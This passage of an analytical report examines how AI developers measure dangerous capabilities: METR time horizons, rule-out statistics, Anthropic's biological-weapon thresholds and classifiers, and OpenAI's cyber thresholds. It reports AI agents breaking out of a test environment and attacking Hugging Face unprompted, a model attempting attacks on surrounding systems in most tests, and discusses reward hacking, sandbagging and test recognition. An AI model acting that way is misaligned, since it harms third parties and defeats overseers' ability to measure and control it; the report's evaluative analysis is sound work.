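In the second row, better performance oddly gives a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, the whole curve has to become shallower to fit the failures, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves reduce the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

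The third row concerns the human times, which are much less precise than the time scale suggests. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Of the 31 longest tasks, METR had measured human times for only five. This noise lengthens the best models' measured horizons, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times were overestimated. The correction involves adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

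The fourth row raises the possibility of contamination, in which a model's training data includes the test tasks or their answers. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes the horizon by 5–10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of machine learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 never solved and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the horizon. That seems likelier than contamination, since Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this type, but the horizon alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

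Most of METR's alternatives shorten the horizon, but counting failed human attempts lengthens it, because the standard method averages only the times of people who finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate.

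METR's data are therefore better evidence about how fast capability is growing than about how capable a given model is. A developer can use the growth rate to decide how often to test, but it needs to know a model's capability level to decide whether the model has reached a fixed threshold.

It's also doubtful that equal ratios of time mean equal steps in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A buffer set as a fixed multiple of the horizon would give very different amounts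 of protection at different points on the scale.

### When models pass nearly everything

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains saturation: a really good model and an extremely good one can both score 100% on a test, so their scores don't distinguish them. In METR's formula, if a model passes every task, a larger time horizon h always fits the results better, so the best estimate is infinite. Even when a model still fails a fair number of tasks, some of the resampled task sets contain few of those failures and produce enormous horizons. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above the estimate than below it. Its upper bound of 66 hours was an extrapolation, since no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

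In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizons page and posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Saturation is a bigger problem for capabilities that are dangerous even when unreliable. An attacker who can try many times may only need a model that succeeds one time in ten. For Opus 4.6, the fitted curve gives a 10% horizon of about 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, and METR had no tasks close to that length to check the estimate against.

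Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they require a lot of human labor. If two people each attempted 31 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 2,480 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person, even if every attempt succeeded. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that several researcher-years went into the incomplete set of human times for two of METR's existing task collections. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues more generally that tests hard enough to put an upper bound on a model's ability become more expensive as models improve.

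In November 2026, METR published a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates, so METR has extended the scale by relying more heavily on its least precise measurements.

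Open-ended work is harder still to score, because no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design AI evaluations and had its own staff grade them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. They nevertheless graded the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Grades like these show progress, but there is no obvious way to get a σ from them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

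Models may be able to handle much longer tasks in tidy tests than in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how models perform on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are unreliable, because Naam derived the extrapolated horizons from a general index of capability and because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. The direction of the gap is more credible, since METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks. A model could therefore reach a capability threshold stated as a time horizon well before it can do the messy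 work that a real attack involves.

### Errors that more tasks would not remove

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that frontier systems' capabilities depend on context, prompting and the tools connected to them. METR tries to limit the problem by choosing its software for each model and checking that the model's token budget was large enough. It also tried replacing its own software with Codex and Claude Code, the coding tools that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and found no significant difference, according to a comment in the same forum discussion. This is reassuring about the tools that existed at the time, but someone may later find a better way to use the same model. Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the gains from better prompting and tools suggest that a tester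 could miss much of what a model can do.

Reward hacking has the opposite effect. It means getting a passing score without doing the task, for example by changing the program that checks the answer. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. Any hacks they miss lengthen the measured horizon. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, undetected hacks in 5% of attempts at tasks near the midpoint would add about 40% to the horizon.

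A model could also underperform deliberately (sandbagging) or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Both problems are worse for a threshold than ordinary noise, because the resampling method treats every recorded failure as real. A model that sandbagged consistently would have a short horizon and could also have a narrow interval. Adding more tasks would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate, as more trawler data would have done for northern cod.

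### What thirty failures rule out

A rule-out test can be much simpler than a time horizon. Suppose that a model fails all of 30 independent attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

If a model fails all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. (This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.) "95% confidence" means that a model with a success rate above 9.5% would fail all 30 attempts less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 9.5%, which would also depend on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

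Whether 30 straight failures are enough evidence depends on the threshold. If the danger begins when a model succeeds half the time, they practically rule it out, because a model at that level would have about a one in a billion chance of failing every attempt. If the danger begins at a 5% success rate, a model exactly at that level would fail all 30 attempts 21% of the time. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

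A 10% success rate may be enough for a person who can try repeatedly and recognise when an attempt has worked. After 22 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 90%. Repeated attempts are realistic when attacking a computer network, but much less so in laboratory work, where each attempt takes time and materials and a failure may be hard to diagnose.

The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent and typical of the work that matters. With six runs per task, as in METR's suite, 30 attempts cover only five tasks. If the model either always passes or always fails each task, six runs provide no more information than one, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks it can do rises from 9.5% to 45%.

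Sandbagging weakens the conclusion further. Let r be the share of attempts in which the model recognises the test and fails on purpose. The testers then see a success rate of p × (1 − r), so the upper bound on p becomes

9.5% / (1 − r).

If r is one half, the bound is 19%. If r is 90%, the bound rises to 95%, so the 30 failures rule out almost nothing. Testers can't estimate r from the failures alone, so they need other evidence, such as signs in the model's written reasoning that it has recognised a test.

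Thirty failures are more convincing when the test is clearly easier than causing the real harm and a necessary step towards it. A model that can't find a known flaw in a small program, given good tools and many tries, is unlikely to find new ones in a well-defended network. That conclusion holds even with a good deal of measurement error, because the real task is so much harder than the test. Once models pass the easy tests, developers have to use tests closer to the real task, and a much smaller measurement error could then make the conclusion wrong, even with the same number of failures.

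## Help with biological weapons: safeguards switched on without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons, although the company had not established that the model needed them. Opus 4 did too well on tests for Anthropic to rule out that it had reached the capability threshold that requires these safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the threshold as "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counted as a basic background. The policy did not quantify "significantly", so Anthropic had to choose a number for its tests.

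### A trial with eight to ten people per group

Anthropic described its main test in the system card, the report released with the model. Contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

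| Group | Average score | Uplift (score divided by the internet-only score) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which Anthropic judged too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

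That was a sensible reading of such a small trial. Anthropic doesn't explain what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations among participants and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the uplift is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, and a model with a true uplift of 2.8 would score 2.53 or lower in nearly 30% of such trials. If they are standard errors of the averages, the range is about 0.8 to 7.6, which includes both no help and a clear danger.

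The trial also could not have shown that a model was past the upper cut-off. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given only a fourfold uplift, which is below that cut-off.

A larger trial would have narrowed the range but left the harder problem of how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure about this. It had derived its cut-offs from an analysis of real-world risk and applied similar ones to written plans, which it considered much weaker proxies. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures.

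The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous capability and a score above 80% as evidence for it. Opus 4 got 83% on one and 72% on the other, with five attempts at each. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 needed to reach the threshold. Deloitte's specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but found that it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

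Easier tests no longer helped much. Even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 outscored experts on a set of virology questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have achieved near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this field.

Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without the stronger safeguards. It scored 55% and 64% on the two virology tasks, both above the 50% mark, so these scores didn't rule out the need for those safeguards either. Anthropic relied instead on the model's weaker results elsewhere, including the uplift trial. This was a reasonable judgement, but it shows that the 50% mark did not by itself determine whether a model got the stronger safeguards.

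### Preparing before the tests came back

Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards if the company could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. But according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already decided, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed, and it expected the first version to need improvement.

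Williams and Freund described an incentive to avoid declaring a threshold crossed. Preparing safeguards early probably weakened that incentive, because a company that has already built them loses little by admitting that it can't rule out danger.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of harmful biological information. Anthropic added rewards for people who found ways around them, and exemptions for vetted users with legitimate needs. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but it has since promised, in version 3.4 of its policy, to maintain or improve them.

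OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the required safeguards, although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

Few companies had direct evidence of how much their models helped people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

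### What happened in the laboratory

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle for novices, a model that improves their written plans may not bring them much closer to a weapon.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot study in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. The people with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may matter less than many people think, though the evidence is weak because the study had only eight participants and the procedures were easy.

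*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a much larger experiment that followed in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled a longer biological procedure. The researchers registered the design in advance.

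Four of the novices with models (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of those without (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the 95% range for the ratio of the two rates is wide, at roughly 0.2 to 2.8. Novices succeeded more often on individual tasks, which gave a somewhat tighter estimate. Those with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task as those without (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

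These results suggest that models of Opus 4's generation were probably below the threshold, at least if Anthropic's 2.8 is a reasonable cut-off for laboratory work. They also weaken the hint from the pilot study, since more than nine in ten novices failed to complete the workflow, with or without a model. But the trial doesn't rule out a real benefit, and its participants may have been less persistent than someone set on causing harm.

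Models helped far more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet attempted four of the sets of tasks, and the novices with models beat them on three. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. A more skilled user might gain more than a trial with novices would suggest.

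Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments give false reassurance because they rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined individual can sometimes get past such barriers, but one person's success with chemistry is weak evidence of how often people would succeed in biology. The laboratory trial is better evidence, but the models it used are about a year and a half old.

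Tests of newer models have not settled the question. *RSP Evaluations*, by hugobowne, summarises a trial reported in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The ratio is again about 2.5, but it could not have exceeded 3.7 whatever the model scored. The count of critical failures is more informative. Participants averaged 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the later Mythos 5 to make such weapons.

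### A narrower threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has a second threshold, for help with weapons that don't yet exist. Under the May 2025 policy, a model reached it if it could substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme. A later version covered models that could "significantly help" such actors. Anthropic changed the wording again in 2026, so a model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main obstacle.

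Anthropic explains the threshold in footnotes to version 3.4. A model reaches it if it lets a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs design and deploy a new weapon capable of doing at least as much damage as COVID-19. The team must be able to do this without recruiting one of the few hundred or so specialists it would have needed with only the AI models of 2023.

The new definition is more concrete than the old one, but also harder to meet. A model that made a team much faster without replacing its specialists would fall short of the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 Risk Report, found that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. The outcome may therefore have been different under the old definition.

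Zvi (2026), in the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the substitution of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. He expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it doesn't reach the threshold. He would prefer that companies make some real sacrifice to keep their original commitments.

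MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines how Anthropic reached the same conclusion for a later model. It raises the concern that the assessment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Such evaluations are hard to repeat for every new model. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

### Eleven months with the classifiers off

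In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons as low but not negligible. It also disclosed that its classifiers had not covered everyone using its models.

Anthropic introduced the safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 it ran no blocking classifiers on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

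Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the human side of all these conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, though less so if Sonnet 5 missed many harmful conversations.

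Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely. It also raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its report at the time had not considered the feedback platforms.

In a separate incident, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to several models. They could use one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks without classifiers to block biological content.

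### When unproven safeguards are worth their cost

Anthropic and OpenAI acted without knowing whether their models had crossed the threshold. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how likely a crossing was and on what the safeguards cost and prevented. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, H the expected harm if it has and there are no safeguards, s the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. The expected benefit is p × H × s, so safeguards are worth switching on when

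p > C / (H × s).

H is not the damage from a successful attack. It is that damage multiplied by the added chance that an attack happens.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose safeguards cost society $100 million a year, including the useful work they block, and an attack would do $1 trillion of damage. If a model past the threshold adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, H is $1 billion. If safeguards prevent half of the harm, the break-even probability is

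100 million / (1 billion × 0.5) = 20%.

The result changes a lot with the assumed chance of an attack:

| Added chance of an attack per year (invented) | Break-even p if safeguards prevent half the harm | Break-even p if they prevent a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Never worth it | Never worth it |

If a developer thought there was a 30% chance that its model had crossed the threshold, and its safeguards would prevent half the harm, it would switch them on in the cases described in the first two rows but not in the third.

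Uncertainty about H favours acting because the break-even probability depends on the average H, which the worst case dominates. If the three rows are equally likely, the average H is $3.7 billion, and the break-even probability for safeguards that prevent half the harm is about 5%, much closer to the figure in the first row than to that in the second. A developer can also switch safeguards on while it gathers evidence and remove them later, whereas a pandemic cannot be reversed.

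Real estimates of the chance of an attack vary even more widely. Zvi reports that, for novel weapons, Anthropic put the chance that a given actor makes a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to about ten such actors.

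The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Zvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of use. By comparison, the Opus 4 trial was uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 in each direction, on the more favourable reading of its errors. A bigger trial would have improved the estimate of p, but H would still have been more uncertain.

There is at least some evidence that people try to misuse chatbots for biological harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But these attempts are weak evidence of how many people could finish a weapon.

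Because of the gap on the feedback platforms, s, the share of harm prevented, may have been much lower than the share of traffic covered. The contractors' exchanges may have been a small part of all use, but a determined attacker looks for the unprotected route, and Anthropic acknowledged that a vendor could probably have hired such a person. A lower s raises the break-even probability, but closing the gap would then make more sense than dropping the safeguards.

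The rule also depends on whose costs and harms are included. A company pays for the computing that safeguards use and loses customers because of them, while most of the harm from a pandemic would fall on other people. A company that considered only its own losses would switch on safeguards too rarely.

### Precaution has risks too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance because both acting and not acting carry risks. A strict drug regulator protects some patients from unsafe medicines but keeps others from medicines that would have saved them, so the principle forbids both approving a drug and withholding it. Sunstein thought people miss this because they pay attention to only some of the risks.

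A biology classifier that blocks a terrorist may also block a scientist working on a vaccine, and people can die when a vaccine is delayed. A rule that requires safeguards whenever a developer can't prove that a model is safe doesn't account for those deaths.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the objection works only against versions of precaution that ignore proportion. He proposed that the version of the principle that recommends a measure must not also recommend against it, and that people should prefer the less costly of the measures that pass this test. Sunstein accepted precautions against catastrophe as long as they take costs into account, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

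Steel's reply answers the general objection, but each safeguard still has to pass the test. The narrow classifiers on Opus 4 probably do, since blocking a small range of weapons-related answers seems unlikely to itself cause a catastrophe. It is less clear that a block on most of biology would pass.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first and passed them to a less capable model, Opus 5 (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but it thought that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift and that misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

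In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology queries passed to Opus 5 by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Most of the improvement came in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

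Some of the remaining blocking is a safety margin. Anthropic sets the classifier to block requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones. It doesn't say how wide this margin is, or what rate of missed dangerous requests the margin is meant to achieve.

The 85% figure also doesn't measure how much biologists have lost. A fallback can mean that a student gets a slightly worse explanation from Opus 5 or that a laboratory can't use the best model for drug design, and the second loss may be far greater. To estimate C in the break-even rule, someone would have to find out how much research the safeguards delayed and how much worse the substitute model was for that research.

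Anthropic wants to reduce the cost, C, by giving verified researchers broader access. This is proportionate, since it need not lower s much if the verification works. But the contractors on its feedback platforms had also passed vetting, so Anthropic would need much better checks than its vendors used.

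## OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for cyberattack

OpenAI, like Anthropic, states its capability thresholds in words. In 2026 its models passed both its cyberattack thresholds, and in July some of the models attacked another company without permission. OpenAI therefore had to apply its wording to a real incident as well as to test results.

### What the definitions leave to judgement

The definitions come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated in April 2025. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026 but still used the 2025 wording for its ratings that September.

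A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (hardened means having strengthened defences), or by automating the search for useful software flaws and their exploitation. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It must be able to do this at "all severity levels" and in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
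- It can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a "high level desired goal".

Almost every qualifier needs judgement:

| Wording | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| "removes existing bottlenecks" (High) | Whether attackers lack the skill that the model supplies, or something else, such as money |
| "reasonably hardened" (High), "hardened" (Critical) | How good the defences must be, and how far apart the two levels are |
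| "all severity levels" | Whether a few serious flaws are enough, or the model has to show the whole range |
| "many", "critical systems" | How many systems, and whether a web browser is one |
| No human intervention | Whether people may choose the target or restart a failed run |
| Novel strategy | Whether a new combination of known techniques counts |
| "high level desired goal" | How much detail the instructions may contain |

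OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but those numbers don't answer any of these questions.

The required response is also open to interpretation. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but specifying safeguards is much easier than building them. Elsewhere the framework is stricter and requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group.

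### An early dispute about High

The first argument over this wording came in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that outside experts said OpenAI had skipped a safeguard that High requires against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do.

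The framework's table supports both readings. The list of required safeguards includes this protection without conditions. The phrase that OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, is in the next column, which describes the risk. The critics seem to have the better reading, since a reader would expect an exception to appear next to the requirement it limits. In any case, five months later a model acting inside OpenAI caused the kind of problem that this safeguard is meant to prevent.

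### Whether the July models were already Critical

OpenAI also rated a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but OpenAI later reported that the main model was an internal research prototype it had not intended to release. The Critical threshold still applied to the prototype, because it covers models whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

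Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, agreed, based on a plain reading of the criteria, because the model had worked independently over a weekend and used several zero-days. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

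Johnston also gave the best argument on the other side, which is that the definition requires zero-days of all severity levels, and it was unclear whether the ones in this incident were serious enough. A model might have to show, for example, that it could take control of the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it was conducting a thorough review.

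Johnston's doubt applies only to the first condition for Critical. The second condition has no severity requirement, and the break-in fits it better. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so they had even less direction than the definition allows. It is still uncertain whether the strategy was novel and the targets were hardened. Hardening is particularly hard to judge after a break-in, because a successful attack makes the defences look weaker than everyone had assumed, so someone who doesn't want to call a model Critical can always say that the target wasn't really hardened.

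The critics therefore had a reasonable but inconclusive case under the second condition. OpenAI has not answered them directly, but in September it called a different model, Astra, the first it was designating Critical, which means it had not given the prototype that rating.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. It said Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the model could act through tools.

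This was the same kind of precaution as switching on biology safeguards without proof. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing for monitoring at about 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. However, work on Astra that met the new requirements continued. Whether this partial halt satisfied OpenAI's promise to halt depends on whether it had "specified" adequate safeguards by then.

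On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model two days later.

The strongest evidence came from long trials on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the browser's normal protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. This is close to the severity that Johnston had thought the definition might require.

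Irregular, an outside testing company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successes used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

So whether Astra met the first condition depends on whether "hardened" means strong defences or the strongest available. OpenAI's reading is defensible, since almost no real system has the strongest defences available. But the company doesn't state which of the two conditions Astra met, and its short summary of the threshold is looser than the definition. The summary refers to "many well-protected systems" and drops both "critical" and "all severity levels". It also rules out only "a person guiding each step", whereas the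 definition rules out human intervention. A threshold worded like the summary would have been easier for the July prototype to reach.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the public release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The framework permits the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI judged that they were. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

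OpenAI also built tests, based on the July incident, that gave models the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added that a model with no failures in such tests isn't necessarily reliable. Still, Sol, the model below the Critical threshold, was more inclined than Astra to attack without being asked, and a capability threshold doesn't measure that inclination.

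OpenAI gave the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same Critical rating when it launched in mid-November.

### The UK test in December

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of both Astra models. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was meant to show whether a model could find and use a way into a network when its builders had not deliberately left one. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI spent five months on the test with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

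| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI concluded that the results supported the Critical rating for both models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely, which also gives some support for leaving it at High.

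AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. That is the right way to test capability, but the attack was also easier because a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended and there were no active defenders. A typical run lasted 15 hours, during which a real company's security team could have noticed the intruder.

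If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to this one network, not to "many", so Zero Energy is better evidence for the second condition, on carrying out a complete attack, than for the first.

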